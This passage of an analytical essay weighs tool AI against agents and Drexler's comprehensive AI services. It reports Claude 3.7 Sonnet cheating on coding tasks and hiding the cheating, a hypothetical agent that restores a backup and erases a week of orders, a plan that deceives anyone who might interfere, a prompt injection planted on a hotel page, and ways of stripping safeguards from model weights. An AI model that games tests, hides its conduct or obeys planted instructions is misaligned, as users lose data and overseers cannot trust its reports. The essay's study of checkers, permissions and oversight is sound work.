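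Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, relies even more on law. In a statement from the institute, he called for "game-changing Tool AI" to strengthen industry, science, education, healthcare and defence. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports his response to commercial competition, which is that companies innovate to meet legal safety standards, as they do with medicines.

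He also answers the fear that China would build AGI if the United States held back. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that only machines would win such a race. A Future of Life Institute newsletter quotes his claim that AGI is so uncontrollable that China won't want it either. The argument could persuade governments to avoid AGI if they agree that nobody could control it. It gives them much less reason to restrict a shopping agent, which people can switch off and whose mistakes cost sums like $31.

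Political support has not developed as Tegmark hoped. In November 2024, he suggested that Elon Musk's influence on Donald Trump could lead to more AI safety standards (Davies, 2024, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*). Trump has since rejected a slowdown and settled for a voluntary accord.

### A predictor in a loop

Suppose a company sells a strong predictor that can suggest possible answers and estimate their probabilities. It has no shell, browser or memory, and the company has not trained it to pursue goals. One customer runs an online shop whose website has stopped working. She writes a short script that does the following:

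1. It sends the predictor her goal, "get the website working", and a record of everything tried so far.
2. It asks for several possible commands, and for the probability that the website will work after each one.
3. It runs the command with the highest probability in a shell on her own server.
4. It adds the result to the record and starts again.

If a is a command, the script chooses:

a* = argmax P(website works | record, a)

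Together, the script and the predictor are an agent. The customer's server provides the shell, the record serves as memory, and the rule of always choosing the highest probability supplies the goal. The company added none of these and may not know about them. Withholding a shell from the predictor restricted the company's own product, but the customer already had a shell.

Suppose the predictor gives a 60% chance of success for restarting the web server, 75% for clearing the disk and 95% for restoring last week's backup. The script restores the backup, which erases a week of orders. All three estimates may have been accurate, but the script didn't request a prediction of what would happen to the orders.

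Bengio and colleagues recognise that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, deliberately or by accident. They propose using another copy of the system to estimate the probability of harm, and withholding the answer if that probability is too high. This could work well for a question about making a biological weapon, but a question about restoring a backup looks harmless unless the checker also has information about what is on the server.

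The seller can at least apply the check if it runs the predictor on its own computers. It might also notice a customer sending hundreds of similar questions, though a scientist comparing compounds might send them too. If customers can download the whole model, they can leave out the check. Aguirre notes that people with full access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also remove its built-in protections. Bengio and colleagues say that dealing with these risks requires laws and international treaties as well as technical measures.

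### Do limits on training or competence last longer?

| Where the limit is | Who can get around it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A customer with a shell | A short script |
| Training | A customer can add a goal from outside, and anyone with the weights can train the model further | A script, or data and computing power |
| Competence | Mainly the developer or a rival | A more capable model |

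The predictor's training didn't prevent the customer from making an agent, but it meant that she wrote the goal herself, can read it, and can end the process by stopping the script. A model that had learned a hidden goal in training might have pursued it whatever she typed. A limit on training therefore protects better against a system with its own aims than against a careless or malicious customer.

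An agent made by wrapping a predictor in a loop may also work less well. A predictor that was never trained to use a shell will probably use one less skilfully than a model trained on thousands of shell tasks, and comparing several commands at every step takes extra computation. These drawbacks discourage people from building such an agent, but they also give them a reason to buy a rival's.

If Anyone Builds It argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on some coding tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. The example shows that common training methods can produce behaviour that neither the developer nor its customers want. It does not show that every way of making a system competent will do so, and Scientist AI is an attempt to find one that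 doesn't.

A limit on competence is the hardest for a customer to get around, because a loop can't easily supply skills that the model lacks. AutoGPT used a similar loop in 2023, but its agents got stuck. Aguirre says a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it do complex tasks without much supervision, and he gives GPT-4 as an example that doesn't qualify. If GPT-4 was passive mainly because it was bad at long tasks, a better model could become autonomous with the same loop.

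This limit hurts sales if it makes a general model worse at everything, since customers pay for competence. It hurts them much less when the product has only one job. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can be superhuman at that task without being able to run a server, and someone who connected it to a shell would gain almost nothing. Aguirre says AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 of the computation used for GPT-4. Narrow scientific tools like this seem to be the products in which a limit on competence can best withstand pressure from customers and rivals.

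Computing caps would limit the competence of general models too, but companies would have a strong reason to get more out of the computation they were allowed. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at that rate, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in five years, a hundredth of the cap. He accepts that governments might have to lower the cap over time and that it could eventually stop being useful.

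Limits on training and competence are therefore harder for customers to get around than limits at the interface, but they do little by themselves to stop a rival. A company can still decide to train its next model on shell tasks because its competitors do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar problem in an economic model of companies racing to build AGI. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Regulating their resources or helping them make binding commitments can improve the outcome under some conditions.

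### How tool AI could still succeed

Much of the value of AI lies in advice, and in some fields waiting for a person delays the work very little. Bengio and colleagues describe how Scientist AI could help with research without running a laboratory. It would propose experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out and add the results to its data. If an experiment takes six weeks, an hour spent reviewing the proposal adds about 0.1% to the time. A rival that skipped the review would gain almost no speed and might waste six weeks on a bad experiment.

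Aguirre similarly argues that biologists and chemists can benefit from AI that doesn't replace them. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. But he thinks waiting is worth it because people could still get most of the benefits later, while a catastrophe might be permanent. That is a good argument for a society, but it will persuade fewer companies, because a company that waits may lose the profits to a rival.

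Companies can also make money from tool AI by selling it to check what agents do. Anthropic and OpenAI already use separate AI reviewers for their coding agents, so there is demand for this. These reviewers are not Scientist AIs, and one of them is itself an agent, but a non-agentic system could replace them if its warnings were more reliable. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose building such a checker by retraining an existing leading model. The checker would not have to compete with agents, because the companies that sell agents would be its customers.

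The protection a checker gives depends on the threshold the seller sets. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each have a 0.5% chance of harm. Every action passes, but on average five of them do harm, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is over 99%. A stricter threshold would help but would block more useful work, and Anthropic chose a more lenient version of its own classifier for much the same reason. The checker could instead assess the total risk of a task, but it would then need to keep a record across many separate questions.

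Tool AI doesn't have to be as profitable as agents if the law stops every company from selling the most dangerous kinds of agent, as it does with untested medicines.

### Why agents might still win

The comparison with medicines fails when customers can change the product after they buy it. A short script can connect an approved predictor to other software, while a patient can't easily turn an approved painkiller into an untested drug. A regulator that approves a predictor would therefore also have to consider what people can connect it to.

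Aguirre anticipates this by counting a system as passive under his liability rules only if it has very little ability to act without a person "even under modest modification". A strong general predictor would probably fail that test, because the customer's script is a very modest modification. Its seller would have to prove safety some other way or face the same strict liability as the seller of an agent. Without the quoted phrase, the predictor would pass, but customers could easily turn it into the kind of system the law was meant to prevent.

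He suggests that developers might get around this problem by training general systems that are bad at planning, or that avoid questions about what to do. Either approach would make the loop less useful, but would also remove much of the advice people want. "Which broadband contract should I choose?" is a question about what to do, and a good answer to "How can I get my website working?" requires a plan.

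Using non-agentic AI to check agents also has a commercial weakness. Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If companies put most of their money into agents, non-agentic systems may fall too far behind to check them well. A market for checkers also depends on people using agents, so its success would not mean the world had kept to tool AI.

Proposals to build only tool AI have become harder to carry out as agents have spread. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues could still point out in their paper that companies had held back from releasing agents that made purchases on their own. Millions of people now use agents with shells or browsers. A law that allowed only systems that advise would take those products away from people who like them, and it would be difficult to enforce against free software on someone's own computer. Aguirre's proposal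 would be easier to introduce because it allows limited agents, but for the same reason it would leave much of today's shell, browser and payment access in place.

### What would settle the disagreement

Supporters of tool AI would have to show that a non-agentic system can do valuable work about as well as an agent. They could give some drug-discovery teams a Scientist AI and similar teams a leading agent for a year, then compare the useful results, the cost and the harm. Better scores on exam questions would be much less convincing, because companies pay for finished work.

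Proponents of tool AI would also have to show that the system stays passive after it leaves the developer. Independent engineers could test this by trying to turn it into an agent, given a week, a shell and a modest budget. If the resulting agent did no better than AutoGPT, that would be good evidence that the limit works, at least until someone found a better way to convert the system. If the agent could do a day's work on a server unaided, a law should treat the original system much like an agent. Supporters of legal limits would need to show that a government could enforce them on downloadable models as well as on large companies.

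People who expect agents to win would have to show that buyers leave advisory products even when a human check takes little effort, as in the six-week experiment. Programmers' dislike of permission prompts doesn't show this, because a coding agent may need approval a hundred times a day. They would also need evidence that a predictor wrapped in a script is nearly as useful as an agent trained to act. If it isn't, the training limit is stronger than they claim, and the main threat to tool AI comes from rival developers, who are easier to regulate than every customer with a script.

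## What does the pressure mean for comprehensive AI services?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) may act, unlike the systems that supporters of tool AI want. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could come to do every task people want done without any single system doing them all. Many services would each do a limited job, such as translating a document or driving a car, and some would build new services. In a talk that EA Global published under the same title (2018), Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

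A service can therefore have a shell or a payment card without contradicting the proposal. For example, a program that pays one invoice and stops fits it well. It would count against the proposal if customers preferred one system that kept broad access to their mail, files, accounts and money across every task, for months or years.

### Bounded tasks, resources and time

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He expects that services will typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service, for example, takes a text and returns it in another language. It might draw on more chemistry and history than any human translator knows, but the job ends with the translation, and acquiring money or computers would only hinder it.

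A developer can set many of these bounds without understanding how the system works internally. The developer chooses what information the service receives, how much computing power it gets, and whether it keeps any memory afterwards. A service can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. Requests between services also leave a record. If a system that organises food production requested help with synthesising neurotoxins, a monitor could raise an alarm without interpreting anything inside the model.

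The same approach covers AI research. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up every task in AI research that people still do. One service might interpret what a client wants, while others propose designs, build and test them, and monitor how they perform. Progress could then accelerate without any system rewriting itself. The finished product wouldn't need to contain the services that built it, and could stay unchanged until the next tested release.

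Drexler also expects developers to pool what their products learn. If 1,000 self-driving cars send their data to one development centre, the centre gathers experience about 1,000 times faster than a single car would, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as much. He treats stable agents with limited jobs, such as these cars, as useful products, but worries about agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals.

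### Why specialists might win

Buyers pay for results, such as a finished design or a safe drive home, and no single result requires every skill. Drexler concludes that an AI company needs a good way to add skills, rather than one system that has them all. He compares this with human organisations, where people learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because the two have little in common, and a chemical company would gain almost nothing by merging the daily work. A general agent would have to contain the same variety of skills inside one system, where nobody could test them separately.

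His most striking technical example is a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training the experts specialised in different aspects of language without anyone assigning their roles. The design allowed the model's capacity to grow about 1,000-fold. This is good evidence for dividing labour but weaker evidence for separate services, because developers trained the experts together as one system, and a customer would use it as one product with one set of permissions.

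Something still has to match each request with a service. Drexler suggests representing both as vectors (lists of numbers), arranged so that similar tasks lie close together. If q is the vector for a request and kᵢ the vector for service i, the system could choose the service with the highest cosine similarity:

chosen service = argmax (q · kᵢ) / (|q| |kᵢ|)

A request for a cheap flight would land near a fare-search service and far from one that proves theorems. A router like this needs a description of what each service does, but not the customer's passwords.

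Drexler accepts that competition will push people to let AI systems make fast decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. He expects the pressure to be weak for strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options. Senior managers also tend to want to keep their authority. This argument is plausible for a company's five-year plan, but it applies less to answering email or reordering printer ink, which people delegate because they find the decisions dull.

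### The planner that joins the services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before one system could do nearly everything, but he doubted that the services would stay separate. He thought that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

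One of Ngo's examples was his own essay. While writing it, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went. It isn't obvious how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Developers might let the parts learn their own way of dividing the work, which often performs better than a division people design. But then nobody would know what each part was for, and the bounds on each service would mean little. Ngo points out that if "service" were defined that loosely, each lobe of a human brain would count as one.

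People use the same faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services likewise need similar abilities, it is probably cheaper to build those abilities once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly, than to train each service separately.

The most important objection for commercial products concerns what Ngo calls an overseer, a service that combines the others to carry out arbitrary requests. It would need to have broad knowledge of the world and follow complicated plans for as long as they took. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, their disagreement is over whether the divided version could compete.

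He also expects companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the owners have little reason to keep the executive. They might combine the systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

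Rohin Shah, in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, summarised Drexler's 210-page report, concentrating on the earlier chapters, which he thought more important to the core model. The discussion that followed considered a service that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another that carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Each has a bounded job, but together they can take on almost any long task. Shah first suggested that the pair wouldn't seek power along the way. A critic replied that the plan could include deceiving anyone who might interfere, and Shah conceded the point. He still saw an advantage, because a person or another program can read the plan before anything happens. The critic answered that someone in a hurry could skip that step. Shah concluded that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough that everyone should accept his position.

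Drexler replies to this kind of objection that unified agents look simpler and more efficient only because the description hides their parts. He argues that a full set of services would include one that coordinates the rest behind a single, seamless interface. When he revisited the proposal four years later in light of large language models, he still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But he admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build general agents unless someone prevents it.

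If the services have a seamless interface, a customer may not be able to tell the two designs apart by using them. The designs differ in which part of the system holds each permission and when that permission ends.

### A trip to Lisbon under both designs

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks her AI assistant to arrange a trip to a friend's wedding in Lisbon, from Friday to Monday, for under £600. In the first design, a planner calls separate services, and she approves the itinerary and both payments. In the second, one personal agent does everything using access she granted months ago.

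| Permission | Separate services: who holds it, and for how long | General agent: how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Call other services | The planner, until it has booked the trip | Permanent |
| Read the calendar | A calendar service, for one query about four days | The whole calendar, until she disconnects it |
| Read public prices | A search service with no personal details, for a few minutes | Permanent, in the browser that holds her logins |
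| Use her passport details | A booking service, until the airline confirms | Until she deletes them from the agent's memory |
| Submit orders | The booking service, for one flight and one hotel, for 30 minutes | On any site where she is logged in, until she logs out |
| Pay | A payment service, for two fixed amounts, once each | Up to a monthly limit, until she removes the card |
| Read messages | An alert service, for airline notices about this trip, until she is home | The whole inbox, until she disconnects it |
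| Send messages | Nobody | Permanent, from her own address |

A hotel page might contain planted instructions telling any visiting AI to send out the traveller's private documents. The search service can't do this because it doesn't have them. It could still return a bad hotel, and the planner might accept it, but the worst likely result is a poor choice that she can reject. The general agent could send out her private information, because it has access to her inbox and passport details when it reads the same page.

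The general agent does much better when something goes wrong. If the airline cancels her flight at 2 a.m. on Thursday, the alert service can notify her, but no service has permission to buy another ticket, and the last cheap seats may be gone by the time she wakes. The general agent can rebook within minutes, tell the hotel she'll be late and email the friend meeting her at the airport.

She could narrow the gap by letting the booking service spend up to £150 on a replacement flight at any time before the trip ends. That permission is still bounded, and it works well if her flight is cancelled. It doesn't help if the hotel closes, unless she planned for that too.

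### How much is one planner worth?

Integration isn't worth much for travel alone. Suppose a traveler takes four trips a year, and using separate services adds five minutes to each because she has to repeat her preferences and check a few extra screens. Few people would give a general agent access to their whole inbox to save 20 minutes a year.

But if an assistant handles ten errands a day, and remembering her circumstances saves half a minute on each, that adds up to about 30 hours a year. The value comes from many small tasks that draw on the same facts about one person, and from surprises such as the cancelled flight. Drexler's chemist and accountant have little useful information to share with each other, whereas a person's calendar, inbox and travel plans constantly overlap. His argument for specialisation is therefore weaker for personal assistants than for industry.

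However, most of the 30 hours comes from shared knowledge, and very little of it requires permanent permissions. A planner could remember that she likes aisle seats and still request access to the airline's site only when she books. But somebody has to grant each request. Ten errands a day with three requests each would mean 30 prompts, and the history of Claude Code's permission prompts suggests that she would soon stop reading them. Software could approve routine requests, which would preserve the time limits but make her safety depend on whether the software approves the right ones.

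A single planner is probably worth having for anyone who uses an agent every day. Giving it every permission permanently adds less, mainly faster responses to unexpected events, but makes it easier to build and less annoying to use. Products built this way may well win in the market as a result, even though a planner with restricted permissions would give customers most of the benefit.

### What sellers have built so far

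The supply of tools looks much as Drexler expected. Most of the public MCP tools that Stein collected are narrow, and agents can call them as needed. Tomašev and colleagues note that some of the more complex agents are already groups of sub-agents under central direction, and that open standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent let agents find and use each other's skills. Several products also use a separate component for checking, such as Codex's automatic reviewer and Sentinel in Meta's Muse. Each ChatGPT Wallet token gives a narrow permission, since it works for only one purchase.

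Less encouragingly, developers download general tools disproportionately often. In early 2025, OpenAI had something close to Drexler's arrangement, with separate products for browsing and research, but it merged them when the tasks turned out not to divide neatly.

The models have also become more general. Drexler expected largely separate systems to handle translation, aircraft design and computer hacking, or at least thought developers could easily build them that way. Today one large language model can translate a contract, write software and find security flaws. This fits Ngo's point about shared faculties better than Drexler's view.

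Using a single model for many services is compatible with the proposal, because Drexler defines services by what they do, not how developers build them. The same model can search for flights in one session and check a payment in another, with different permissions and no shared memory. But he also wants diverse, independent systems to criticise and test one another. If an agent and its reviewer run on the same model, they may miss the same problems.

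Personal agents such as Scout and OpenClaw depart furthest from the comprehensive AI services model because they can keep broad access from one task to the next. Even a single weekly task needs permissions that last at least a week, and in practice they tend to last until the user remembers to remove them.

Sellers have their own reason to want this, because the company that owns the planner sees everything its customers ask for and can decide which shop or airline gets the order. Customers will also find it harder to leave a company that has stored their preferences. These advantages come from owning the customer relationship, so they would exist even if separate services did the work equally well.

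Other companies want the same relationship, which limits how much any one planner can access. Amazon has already blocked Muse, and if airlines and banks did the same, people might end up with several assistants, each with access to part of their lives. That would restrict access roughly as Drexler wants, though for reasons mostly unrelated to safety.

### Bounded agents that are powerful together

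Limiting each service may not limit what the services can do together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, which cites Drexler's model as a precedent, Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents that produce a financial report. One directs the work, one searches for news and company filings, one extracts the figures, and one runs code to analyse trends. None of them could write the report alone. The researchers think general intelligence might first appear this way, as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills and access.

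The same thing can happen with harmful actions. In the Lisbon example, suppose the alert service can read a message with a passport scan attached but can't send anything, and a new messaging service can write to hotels but has no private documents. Each looks safe on its own, but if the planner passes the alert service's output to the messaging service, the passport can go to a fake hotel. Drexler's principle that a service can't leak what it doesn't have protects the customer only while someone controls what the services pass to each other.

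A patchwork could also become more capable without any change in its members. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better program for dividing up tasks might suddenly raise the ability of a whole network, and that testing each agent beforehand would not reveal this. The network might have no central planner, since agents could borrow or buy skills from one another. They could also pay people to do the few steps they can't do themselves. Agents that run on copies of one model and exchange messages far faster than people can may coordinate more easily than a human company does.

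Drexler foresaw that combined services might behave in unexpected, agent-like ways, and called for more research on this. He expected developers to notice the combinations that caused trouble and avoid them. A company that builds all its own services might manage that, but it is much harder in an open market, because different people maintain the tools and Stein's collection alone allows more than 15 billion pairs of them.

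Tomašev and colleagues propose controls on the connections between agents. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, that determines which tools and data it can use. An agent that runs code could contact one that holds data only through a monitored gateway. Anyone who stopped an agent would also need to stop the subtasks it had handed to others. Overseers would try to spot a patchwork forming by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and looking for clusters that keep working closely together.

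These proposals are for a large future network, and the paper reports no experiment showing such a network becoming generally intelligent. The leak in the passport example could happen in a less advanced system, so some of the controls would already be useful.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks also use computing power and time, which could put careful agents at a disadvantage. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risk of a complex task is hard to estimate in advance. A booking service that rejects any data from an inbox would book fewer trips than its rivals, and most customers would notice the failed bookings long before the better protection.

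### Which bounds competition wears away

Commercial pressure favours the part of Drexler's proposal about how companies produce AI. Businesses buy narrow agents for narrow jobs. Specialised tools are cheap to add, and AI agents already help build many of the new ones. People who run companies will probably also keep the biggest decisions for themselves for some time, if only because they like making them.

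The bounds on duration and shared access have much weaker commercial support. A company can use hundreds of specialised services and still give its planner permanent access to all of them, so successful specialisation doesn't guarantee the safety Drexler hoped it would bring. Payments are the main exception so far, because banks and shops can insist on limits.

Open-ended goals are another weak point. Drexler says that agents built simply to make money would pose "particularly difficult problems". Such agents obviously appeal to investors, and competition between specialised services does nothing to reduce that appeal.

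Time limits on unused access may be the easiest bound to keep. The woman who flew to Lisbon in May doesn't need her assistant to hold the airline login in July. If that access expired when she got home, she would only have to log in once more before her next trip. A seller could test whether such limits drive customers away by ending unused permissions after 30 days for half its customers and comparing how many in each group stayed. If hardly anyone left, competition would not explain why the permissions had been permanent.
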